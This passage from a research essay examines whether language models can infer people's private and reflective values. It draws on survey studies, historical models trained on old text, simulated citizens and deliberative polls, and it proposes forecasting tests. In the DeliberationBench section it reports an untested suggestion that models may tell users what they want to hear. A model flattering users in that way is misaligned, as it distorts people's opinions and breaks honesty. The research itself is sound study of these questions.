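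The real and predicted gaps are both calculated from the same surveyed willingness, so their correlation of 0.77 could be high even if Claude's own estimates are mediocre. The average error in the estimated beliefs is easier to interpret. It was about 7.6 points when Claude had only the country's name and about 5 when it also had the surveyed willingness. An ordinary regression on the same country data did about as well as Claude's best results.

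Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether the models had memorized the published survey, but could not fully rule it out. When they put the wrong country's name on a set of data, the errors changed by less than a point. This counts against simple recall, but it also suggests that the models relied little on what they had learned from text about particular countries when the survey figures were available.

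The study therefore does not show that a model can recover private attitudes from text alone. The models estimated what people believe about others, even when they did so accurately from only a country's name. Adding the worldwide gap of 29 points to those estimates would not reliably give private willingness. The gap was 12 points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea, so the result would be off by at least 15 points in both. The models were also less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access, where there is probably less text to learn from.

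The survey may not have recorded private attitudes perfectly either. Respondents could say they would give up 1% of their income without paying anything, and some may have said yes because it sounds generous. If so, part of the 29-point gap exists because respondents overstated their own willingness to give, and their guesses about one another were less mistaken than they seem.

A more direct test would be to ask a model to estimate the results of both a list experiment and direct questions on the same subject, without giving it either figure. The list experiment would have to have been run after the model's training ended, and its figure would have to differ from the one direct questions gave. A model that estimated only the direct figure correctly would have learned stated opinion, and one that also estimated the list experiment's figure correctly would have learned something about private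 attitudes.

### Simulated respondents and the approved answer

When models answer surveys in place of people, they often favor the socially approved answer more than people do. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models 5,441 invented profiles, with details such as age, race and party, and asked them questions from a 2020 American election survey. On average across the nine questions with a clearly approved answer, the models favored it more than people had, by 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B on a scale from −1 to 1. On a question scored by the share choosing the approved answer, a difference of 0.2 means that this share was 20 percentage points higher among the simulated people than among the real ones.

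Researchers often reassure human respondents that nobody will judge them. When Chapala and colleagues gave the models the same reassurance, it did not reliably reduce the slant in their answers, and it made GPT-4.1-mini's answers more slanted. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking the question directly, reduced the slant for GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama model but not for the larger Llama.

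The third-person result fits the earlier finding that models can describe a group's opinions better than they can answer as its members. But the slant may come partly from a political lean in the models, not only from a preference for approved answers. The two would look much the same, because on all nine questions the approved answer was also the one that left-leaning respondents favored more.

If people in the original survey also gave answers that were more socially approved than their private attitudes, then models that lean further in the same direction are farther from those attitudes than from the survey answers. Correcting the models to match the survey would leave the respondents' own bias in place.

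### Agents that hide assigned beliefs

A model may still have learned from text that people hide their views, and may be able to imitate this. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 AI agents discussed 100 policies, such as a requirement to return to the office. In each group, 16 agents had instructions to oppose the policy privately and four to support it. The dissenters conformed in their public statements 64% to 94% of the time, depending on which of eight models played them.

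This is partly because YS told the dissenting agents that others seemed supportive and that their goal was to fit in. YS also counted neutral statements as conforming, so an agent that avoided the question scored the same as one that praised the policy. When YS removed both instructions, conformity was still 52% to 92%, so the explicit prompting was not necessary. But the agents still had a belief labeled as private and a conversation in which to hide it.

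After the discussion, YS asked agents playing three of the models what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, and the models' average estimates were 66%, 49% and 42%. The agents reproduced the misjudgment as well as the conformity. However, YS chose every private belief in advance, so the simulation cannot show whether a model would discover a hidden majority that nobody had described to it.

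YS had no matching human groups, so it is unclear whether the models conform more than people would. An agent that spoke up against the policy rarely started a wave of open dissent, and YS concludes that simulations may make norms look more stable than they are. That may be right, but YS counted a wave only if opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points, a much larger change than the 9-point rise in job-service sign-ups in Riyadh after men learned the true count of their neighbors' opinions.

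## Recorded moral reflection as evidence of idealized values

Even with data on every private attitude in the invented company, a model might be unable to predict how many employees would, on reflection, favor reporting, because that depends on who would change their minds. Opinion surveys rarely record this, but philosophers, judges, campaigners and memoirists often explain in their writing what made them or their opponents reconsider.

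### What records of changed minds contain

In 1785, the University of Cambridge held a Latin essay contest on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson entered mainly to win the prize. What he read about the slave trade appalled him, and after winning he gave up a career in the church to campaign against it. He published the essay in English in 1786, so readers can follow the evidence and arguments that persuaded him.

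John Newton changed his mind much more slowly. He captained slave ships until 1754 but condemned the trade publicly only in 1788, in a pamphlet that confessed his own part in it. He had seen the trade at first hand, so his case suggests that people can know the relevant facts for decades before they draw a moral conclusion from them.

Courts publish the reasoning of both majority and dissenting judges. In 1986, the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy by five votes to four. Lewis Powell, one of the five, said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake. In 2003, the court overruled the decision and adopted the analysis of one of the 1986 dissenters.

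Pretraining rewards a model for predicting all of this. To predict how one of Clarkson's arguments continues, it helps to know which facts troubled people who had accepted the trade, and which of their own principles condemned it. From many such records, a model might learn general patterns, for instance that people who hear from the victims of a practice turn against it more often than toward it. The model could then apply that pattern to customs that most people still accept. Leibo and colleagues hold that norms change through repetition rather than reflection. Clarkson's essay shows that text contains reasoned changes of mind as well as habits, but it doesn't refute their claim, since one man's opinion is not a norm.

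### Bentham's unpublished argument

Around the time Clarkson was writing his essay, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote one on sex between men, which English law punished with hanging. Bentham asked what harm it did. Some writers said it made men weak, and he answered that it had been common among Greek and Roman soldiers. Others said it would shrink the population, and he answered that by the same reasoning the state would have to punish monks for celibacy. He concluded that the law rested largely on disgust, which he did not accept as a reason to punish anyone.

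Bentham never published the essay. England last hanged men for sodomy in 1835, kept the death penalty for it until 1861, and legalized private sex between adult men only in 1967. The full essay first appeared in print in 1978.

A learner in 1785 that had read Bentham's papers and everything else in English would have found one essay on his side and a mass of sermons, statutes and trial reports on the other, so counting opinions would have been useless. It could have noticed that Bentham's factual claims were checkable, that he turned his opponents' own reasons against them, and that he risked his reputation and gained nothing. These are sensible signs of a good argument. However, a reader who believed that God had forbidden the act Bentham wanted to legalize would have rejected his premise that the law should punish only harm, and nothing in the record would have compelled that reader to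 accept it.

Many failed arguments showed some of the same signs. In the 1850s, the Virginia writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery would be good for white laborers too, because factory owners, unlike slaveholders, had no duty to support workers who were old or sick. He drew on reports of misery in English factories that reformers also cited. His conclusion was unpopular even in much of the South, and it stayed unpopular.

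Popularity among reformers is no better a guide. In 1930, a learner looking for causes that were gaining ground would have found compulsory sterilization. Indiana had passed the first such law in 1907, and the US Supreme Court had upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one in 1927. Respected scientists backed the laws, and supporters said the laws would reduce suffering. The learner would also have found a national ban on alcohol, which the United States repealed in 1933.

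A careful learner might still have distinguished Bentham from the supporters of sterilization. The supporters' claims about heredity were often false, as critics had begun to point out, and the supporters seldom consulted the people whom the laws would sterilize. But a learner that counts this failure to consult against them is using a moral standard, that the people a policy affects should have a say. If it learned that standard from past reforms that people still approve of, it would be trusting present approval to identify which reforms were improvements, even though reflection is supposed to test present approval.

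### Survivors, winners and changes without reasons

Even a perfect judge of arguments could assess only the arguments that survive. A model trained on everything published by 1930 would not have read Bentham's essay. Historians have the essay because Bentham was famous and his papers were kept together. If an unknown clerk wrote the same thing in 1785, his work is probably lost. Slaveholders prevented most enslaved people from learning to write, so the record of the debate over slavery contains far more from white participants than from enslaved people, who had the most at stake.

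The written record also overrepresents the winning side. Once a cause wins, publishers reprint its pamphlets, schools assign them, and people who came to support it have good reason to describe their change of mind. Those who moved the other way are more likely to keep quiet. Suppose that 100 people come to support a reform and 100 come to oppose it, and that 30 of the first group and 5 of the second write about it. The record would show six conversions toward the reform for every one away from it, although the actual numbers were equal. In the example of the invented company, a model would badly misjudge the balance between *a* and *b*.

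Opinion and law can also change without anyone being persuaded. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. The restoration owed more to power than to a better argument. Opinion sometimes shifts because one generation replaces another, even if nobody changes their mind. If a town has 500 old people, 20% of whom accept a practice, and 500 young people, 80% of whom accept it, then half the town accepts it. Once 500 newcomers who think like the young have replaced the old, 80% will accept it.

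Texts also do not record where reflection ends. Clarkson's essay follows his change from indifference to opposition and goes no further. A long series of such changes may suggest a direction, but estimating how much further reflection would go requires an assumption about how reflection works.

### Models trained on the past

Researchers have begun to train models on old text, which in principle lets them check whether a model could have foreseen a later change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such models in *ProgressGym* because they worry that models trained on current opinion will reinforce it in their users and so preserve moral blind spots. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained 18 models, two for each of nine centuries. More than two thirds of the collection is legal text, judging by the sizes they report for each source.

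In one test by Qiu and colleagues, an AI system receives the preferences of the century models one century at a time, and its score depends on how closely its values match those of later centuries. Some systems only retrained on each new century, while others extended the trend in preferences and trained on the forecast. The best score was 31.7, from a system that only retrained. The best system that extrapolated scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

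The century models are also poor stand-ins for people of the past, because each began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The scoring is a deeper problem, because it rewards a system for resembling later centuries, even though Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. If slavery had spread instead of ending, the test would have counted its spread as progress.

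A model trained from scratch on old text gets no head start from modern writing. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie this way, using 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text published before 1931. They released the 13-billion-parameter model in April 2026. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and 2026 as a world of railways and ten-day steamship crossings from London to New York. These answers extend the trends and hopes of the period, much as a learner in 1930 might have extended the trend toward sterilization.

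Talkie's developers found that some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War had slipped through their filters for later text, for example because libraries misdate books and publishers add new prefaces to old ones. They taught it to converse partly with etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, which mostly record surface norms. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well it followed instructions, and they accept that this introduced some anachronism. Opinion from the 1930s, Victorian manners or the 2026 model used as a judge could therefore have influenced the conversational version's moral judgments.

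*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such models represent the period from 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions based on 187 texts. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British commission wrote in 1882 that his advocacy was decisive, but an Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay intervened. The model has to answer as the historian would, which takes more than a vague sense of what people thought at the time. The same skill matters for moral reflection, which requires knowing both sides of a dispute.

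On open-ended questions, Underwood and colleagues checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several false or anachronistic ones. Talkie did so 25% of the time, compared with 14% for a version trained on web text. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical models did worse than commercial ones, and the researchers found none fully persuasive. Old text seems to help a model recognize how people of the period wrote, while writing a convincing answer seems to depend more on general ability.

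Even a perfect score would be evidence only about texts. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, public discourse and populations. For example, a model might show that surviving books from 1930 rarely defend sex between men. It would take more evidence to show that authors avoided the subject because they could not discuss it safely, and more still to show that most people condemned it. Even that would not show what those people would have thought after reading Bentham.

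Modern opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, so nobody can compare talkie's answers with a survey from 1930. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) did not need such a survey for *Time Machine Experiments*, in which 240 people predicted whether an AI would judge various situations good, bad or neither. Half were assigned to talkie and half to GPT-5.5. People tend to believe that past generations were more moral, and this belief weakened more among those who had interacted with talkie. Yakura and colleagues state that the interaction does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Their result shows that old text can prompt reflection in people today, but not what conclusions they should reach.

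### Forecasting survey answers

Recent opinion is easier to check. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, gave models past results from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, and asked them to predict later ones. On historical data, the models' forecasts beat standard trend extrapolation by a factor of about 2.2.

In one test, an older OpenAI model predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from data up to 2010. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. It also got the direction right for 14 of the 15 answers that changed. But the model's training data ran to September 2021, so it may have covered most of the change being predicted.

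The test of GPT-4o was fairer because its training data ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. At the 2018–2021 pace, it would have reached 67% in 2024. GPT-4o predicted 69%, with a range of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 55%.

Part of the fall since 2021 may come from a change in method. The survey used face-to-face interviews until 2020, a mixture of methods in 2021 and mostly web forms from 2022. People may be more candid on a web form, so some of the earlier approval may have been politeness toward the interviewer. But this explains little of the fall, because approval was still 61% in 2022, when most people were already answering online. Approval fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and in every age group. Ghenis suggests that political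 campaigns may have caused a temporary dip.

The failed forecast shows how easily a model can wrongly extrapolate a long trend. Even a correct forecast would not have revealed reflectively endorsed values, because the percentages don't show why opinion changed. Support may have risen because people met gay friends and relatives and reconsidered, and fallen because politicians attacked gay people, or each change may have had several causes.

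Ghenis recognizes this difficulty and proposes forecasting what people would think if they had material security, good information and time to deliberate. As a clue, he notes that 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. He acknowledges that richer people also differ in education and in where they live, so the gap may have little to do with security. A larger problem is that nobody can survey people living under conditions that don't yet exist. Correctly forecasting opinions in 2024 would be only indirect evidence that a model could forecast the opinions of those people.

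### A model that stops at 1990

Nate Soares proposed a different test in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Researchers would train a model only on data up to 1990, or on data with everything written by the community around Yudkowsky removed, and then ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. The statistician I. J. Good had described such machines in 1965, so the question would make sense to the model. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to answer with something like CEV.

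He would also have accepted related ideas, such as telling a machine to find out what is good by some reliable method, without telling it what is good. Its goal could also be defined as whatever a person would decide if they could think in isolation for a very long time. The model needs to identify why a list of good outcomes is inadequate and come up with an indirect approach on its own.

By 1990, philosophers had already published many of the ideas needed. Rawls described reflective equilibrium in 1971, Brandt tied rational desires to full information in 1979, and Railton introduced the informed adviser in 1986. A model that passed would have combined these ideas with Good's machine. That would still be impressive, since many human discoveries combine existing ideas, but it would not show that the model had invented moral philosophy from nothing.

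No existing model is suitable for the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares historical models whose training data end between 1875 and 1930, the largest of which is talkie. Those dates are all too early, before anyone had built an electronic digital computer and decades before Good described superintelligent machines. The models are also small. Talkie can write some working computer programs from examples, but only one-line programs or slight variations on the examples. In its best result, it worked out how to decode a cipher by replacing an addition with a subtraction. If a model of this size failed to invent CEV, that would be weak evidence about larger ones.

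The most capable models have the opposite problem, because their training data includes discussion of CEV. Instructing them to ignore it is not equivalent to excluding it from training. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that when models are told to adopt an earlier cutoff, later knowledge still affects their answers, especially when it bears only indirectly on the question. A large model could in principle be trained only on text up to 1990, but most writing from 1931 to 1990 is still under copyright, and talkie's developers have already found it hard to keep later text out of the training data.

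### Moral discovery without a proof checker

In 2023, one of Barnett's commenters judged that working out people's reflective values was about as hard as scientific invention, and therefore far beyond GPT-4. In 2026, however, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, at least one of them with a completely new construction. If the commenter's comparison is right, difficulty alone no longer puts moral deliberation beyond AI systems.

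Researchers in machine ethics have also revised their opinions. Lazar thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. This judgment is based on experience with the models, and moral discovery requires more than better-than-median reasoning, but the claim would have been hard to defend when GPT-4 appeared.

A model's success in mathematics depends on being able to check its proofs. When it writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step, so the model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Developers can also reward it during training for proofs that pass. Moral arguments have no such test, which affects how much a capable model can gain by trying many of them.

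Suppose that a model produces 10,000 new moral arguments and that one in 1,000 is sound, meaning that people would still accept it after any amount of further reflection. A perfect checker would find all ten sound arguments. Human judges who accept 90% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones would accept nine sound arguments and about 500 unsound ones, so fewer than 2% of the arguments they accepted would be sound. Producing a million arguments would not improve that percentage. Better judges would, and so would a model that produced a smaller share of unsound arguments, but developers would need some way to recognize unsound arguments to train such a model.

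In *Chronologic*, models that reason before answering could usually tell that their own weak answers were worse than the authentic one, even though they had failed to write a good answer. This gives some hope that models can recognize quality more easily than they can produce it. But the options in that test included an authentic answer from the archive, and no such answer exists for a new moral claim.

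Researchers can partly check a moral argument in several ways. They can test its factual premises, a check that would have counted heavily against the case for sterilization. They can look for contradictions with principles that the argument's supporters hold, as Bentham did with the celibate monks. They can present the argument and the best replies to ordinary people, as deliberative polls do with policy questions, and see who changes their mind. They can also ask people who have lived with a reform for years whether they would go back. A claim that passed all these checks would deserve a good deal of confidence.

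None of them can verify a moral argument the way a proof checker verifies a proof. An argument can have true premises and no contradictions and still start from a principle that others reject, as Ruth's two stable views did. Skilled persuasion can change minds without good reasons, and people raised under a bad custom may approve of it for life. Approval by contemporaries is least reliable for the arguments that matter most here. If Bentham had published his essay in 1785, most of his readers would probably have rejected it, and a system that kept only what they accepted would have discarded it.

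## Whether models predict how opinions change after deliberation

Deliberative polls are the closest researchers have come to measuring reflection. Organizers survey people before and after a modest version of idealized reflection, so the polls can separate its effect from other causes of opinion change better than a long-running survey can.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked in America in One Room, which brought American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

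1. Organizers recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters and surveyed them on 47 policy proposals.
2. The participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked these for accuracy and balance.
3. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to hint at their own opinions.
4. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
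5. The participants answered the same survey again in confidence. They took no group votes and did not have to reach agreement.

A control group of 844 people answered both surveys without the materials or the discussions, and their opinions hardly changed. The opinions of the participants in Dallas changed a great deal, as these figures from the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* show.

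| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 37% | 22% |
| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay | 65% | 79% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 54% | 39% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 43% | 13% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47% | 74% |
| Pay public college tuition for students who can't afford it | 47% | 43% |

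Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell by about half, and Democratic support for the newborn bond fell by 40 percentage points. But the parties did not converge on a Green New Deal. The gap between their average ratings grew from 4.6 to 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the change was not statistically significant.

### What a weekend leaves out

A weekend is much shorter than the year of thought and fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate. Group sessions in Dallas lasted 90 minutes. If each of the five issues had one session, a group had less than ten minutes per proposal, or about 45 seconds per member. Participants' average score on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, so they learned something but were still far from fully informed.

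People may also give too much weight to the last thing they hear. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) examined what participants wrote at the end about what the government should do next. Many asked it to protect or compensate people living near the plants, a subject the course materials had barely mentioned. But shortly before the final survey, a speaker for the side that wanted to halt construction had described those residents' suffering. Kim and Yim attribute these requests to recency bias. The speech may instead have raised a consideration that participants would still have found important a year later, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the answers they gave that afternoon.

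Organizers also have to choose the experts and the arguments, so a deliberative poll still has the problem of who picks the procedure. But its results are the best available evidence of how a cross-section of people revise their opinions when they hear both sides.

### Talking to a model instead of to other voters

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for judging how AI models influence people. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals from those polls. Half the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, energy and voting rules.

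Participants rated the proposals before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support in these conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01) and the other political questions (*p* = 0.02). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of it, so discussing the topic seems to have mattered, not just using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

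The conversations with models did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, though. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between them shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. After the conversations with models, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

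Both findings can hold because the same average shift can come from different groups moving. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and they initially rate a proposal 8 and 2 on average. If deliberation moves these ratings to 7 and 4, the overall average rises from 5 to 5.5 and the gap between the parties falls from 6 to 3. If conversations with a model move them to 8.5 and 2.5, the overall average also rises to 5.5, but the gap stays at 6.

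This experiment measured how models influence people. It did not test how well models predict the way people's opinions change on reflection, because nobody asked them for a prediction. In the invented company, a model could move support for reporting from 55 toward 70 by telling employees about the dismissals and bonuses, even if it could not have predicted that their opinions would change. The model would only need to identify the relevant facts, which is useful, but the employees would do the reflecting.

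### Simulated citizens

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) instead had models play the people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, they gave six models profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans, with details such as age, education, region and a short life story. Each simulated citizen chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys.

The main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, missed the survey results by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups, and by 31 when Jang and colleagues compared whole populations question by question. Its answers were much too uniform. For example, essentially all of its simulated citizens preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real Koreans. Guessing 50% on all eight questions would have missed by only 9 points.

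Part of the gap could come from the format, since the real respondents had ranked longer lists of options. But when the citizens simulated by GPT-6-sol received the original questionnaire, the gap was still 31 points on the seven questions that allowed a comparison. The other models missed by 23 to 31 points. Jang and colleagues always had the models answer as individuals. Earlier experiments found this less accurate than asking for a group's percentages directly.

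Then the simulated citizens debated in groups of six, with three on each side at the start. Everyone spoke once in each of three rounds, and Jang and colleagues polled them privately after each round. The transcripts look like real deliberation, with respectful replies and reasons on both sides. By the end, between 41% and 50% of the citizens had changed sides, depending on the model.

To test whether the discussion caused these changes, Jang and colleagues reran the groups, letting each citizen see only its own earlier remarks. Between 39% and 44% of citizens still changed sides, and for five of the six models, the average number on each side at the end was nearly the same as in the open debates. The other speakers influenced some groups, mostly on the one question that really divided GPT-6-sol's citizens, but most of the changes did not depend on them.

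Discussion contributed little in the simulation, but it seems to matter more for people. According to Fishkin and colleagues, in earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts of the process, participants who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If that holds generally, much of the opinion change in a deliberative poll comes from the discussion.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

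Jang and colleagues also compared simulated deliberation with the South Korean reactor poll. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, 471 people spent 33 days considering whether to resume construction. They received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, then met for three days of presentations, small-group discussions and questions to both sides. In the end, 59.5% favored resuming construction, although 53.2% wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run.

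The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of real people who had answered the first survey. The simulated participants gave an initial opinion, read a short summary of each side's case, and debated in groups of six. The table gives the share who favored resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
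|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting the reactors. Hiding the other speakers' remarks again made fairly little difference, at most 9 points. A prediction that the real panel would not change its mind would have been off by 2 points, while the models were off by 10 to 29.

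The panel looks steady partly because the figures leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. When everyone is counted, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes the head of the commission as saying that many people in their 20s and 30s changed their views. The real deliberation therefore settled many opinions but left the balance between the two sides almost unchanged.

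Much of the error was also there before deliberation began. DeepSeek's share rose by 2 points from start to end, almost exactly as the panel's did, but it started 28 points too low. GPT-6-sol's share fell by only 3 points. With six models and one poll, a close match in the amount of change could easily be luck, but starting at the wrong level and mispredicting how people change their minds are separate failures. Qwen's share fell by 46 points, and its results suggest both failures.

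The poll was famous, and when asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether this affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues repeated it with an invented name for the plant. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved farther from it, so knowledge of the outcome does not explain the mismatch.

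That control also shows that a simulation may reveal little about a model's knowledge, because each model could state which side won and still simulate a public that chose the other side.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the discussion was much more limited than the real one. It had no moderators, expert presentations or questions to experts, and each speaker contributed only a few sentences per round. The summaries were very short, at about 340 Korean characters each, and reading them moved five of the six models toward halting construction. Different summaries might have moved them in another direction. The models answered without reasoning first, and five facts from a survey record leave out most of what might sway a person. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals and could not see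 who changed their mind.

### Moving people and imitating them

These results are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues because the two studies tested different abilities, and a model can have one without the other. In *DeliberationBench*, the models supplied information and arguments, and real people decided what to make of them. In the Korean study, the models had to decide as those people would.

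The measures differed too. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the same proposals gained and lost support, which allows large errors in the size of each change. Jang and colleagues measured how close the final percentages were, so an error in the starting opinions counted against the models even if they reproduced the change correctly.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared simulated changes in opinion with real ones. They built personas of the America in One Room participants and surveyed the personas before and after showing them balanced briefings. Their main results concern five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "those people" think clearly. The real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points out of 10. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile by 0.50 points. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3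 became less hostile, by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed.

When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points among both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas. More than half of Gemini's original drop of 1.36 points could therefore have come from reading any text, rather than from responding to arguments.

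Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the personas only read briefings while the people also spent a weekend together. They count DeepSeek's unchanged opinions as a failure, but if information alone rarely changes people's opinions, real participants might have responded similarly after reading the same briefings at home.

### A direct test

None of the three studies asked a model to predict people's average opinion after they had read the material and discussed it for a weekend. There is some reason to think that a model could. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human predictors, even on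 studies that were not public when its training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects.

Unlike Jang and colleagues' approach, comparing two simulated groups largely cancels out errors in the starting opinions, because they affect both groups. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments and with differences between demographic groups. A weekend of discussion resembles a field experiment more closely than reading a paragraph in an online survey does.

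A direct test could work as follows.

1. Researchers choose a deliberative poll that will take place after a model's training data ends, and record the model's forecasts before the final survey. Otherwise the model might simply remember the result, as all six did with Shin-Kori.
2. They give the model the questions, the briefing materials, the schedule and the average opinions from the first survey. Supplying those averages keeps errors about present opinion out of the result.
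3. The model states the average it expects for each proposal after deliberation, for all participants and for each party. It does not play any of them.
4. Researchers compare its forecasts with the actual results, with the forecasts of people who had the same information, and with the assumption that nothing changes.

In the invented company, this would mean giving a model the initial figure of 55 and everything the employees are about to hear, then checking whether it predicts 70.

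The scoring matters because a correlation would hide the exaggeration that researchers keep finding. Let *b* be the average opinion on a proposal before deliberation, *a* the average afterward and *f* the forecast. A suitable score over all the proposals is

1 − Σ(*f* − *a*)² / Σ(*b* − *a*)².

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no change scores 0. If a model gets every direction right but predicts changes *k* times the true size, its score is 1 − (*k* − 1)². It scores 0.75 if its predictions are half the true size, 0 if they are double, and −15 if they are five times the true size. Predicted and actual changes would be perfectly correlated in all three cases.

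Suitable polls are still taking place. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* describes one in which 175 voters answered questions about 65 proposals before and after a weekend in Philadelphia. This sample is somewhat small. If individual ratings change with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average change on one proposal has a standard error of about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the 523 people who finished in Dallas. Researchers would probably need to combine several polls.

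Researchers would also need to rule out forecasts that rely on a rule of thumb. In Dallas, the most polarizing proposals generally lost support, so a model could do fairly well by predicting a drop for anything that sounded extreme, without taking the arguments into account. A formula that applies the same rule would be a good additional baseline. If the model beat it, that would be evidence that the model's forecasts reflect something about how people weigh these particular considerations.

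The same polls could show whether people reach different opinions depending on what they read first, as Ruth did with honesty and kindness. To be fair to both sides, the Shin-Kori organizers reversed the order of the two sides' chapters in half of the sourcebooks. If organizers published the final opinions of the two groups of readers separately, researchers could measure the effect of order and ask a model to predict that as well.

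## Which target the complexity argument requires

Whether a model must be able to forecast deliberation depends on what it is for. According to the complexity-of-value argument, a powerful optimizer with a simplified version of human values would produce outcomes that people reject. Readers often conclude that a machine must get human values exactly right, which could mean any of three different demands.

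### Three demands on a machine's knowledge

A machine might have to judge familiar cases as people do. It might also have to correctly judge the strange cases that a powerful search would pick out. Or it might have to give the verdicts people would reach on reflection. The story of the burning building shows how these requirements differ.

| Demand | What it means in the burning building | Which steps of the argument require it |
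|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | The machine can tell that the user wants the mother alive, unburned and free of trauma | Those about the many parts of human values (1 to 3) and the failure of hand-written exceptions (6) |
| Accuracy on cases that a strong search selects | The machine also gives a low score to the exploding gas main and to every other strange route out of the building | Those about powerful search (4 and 5) |
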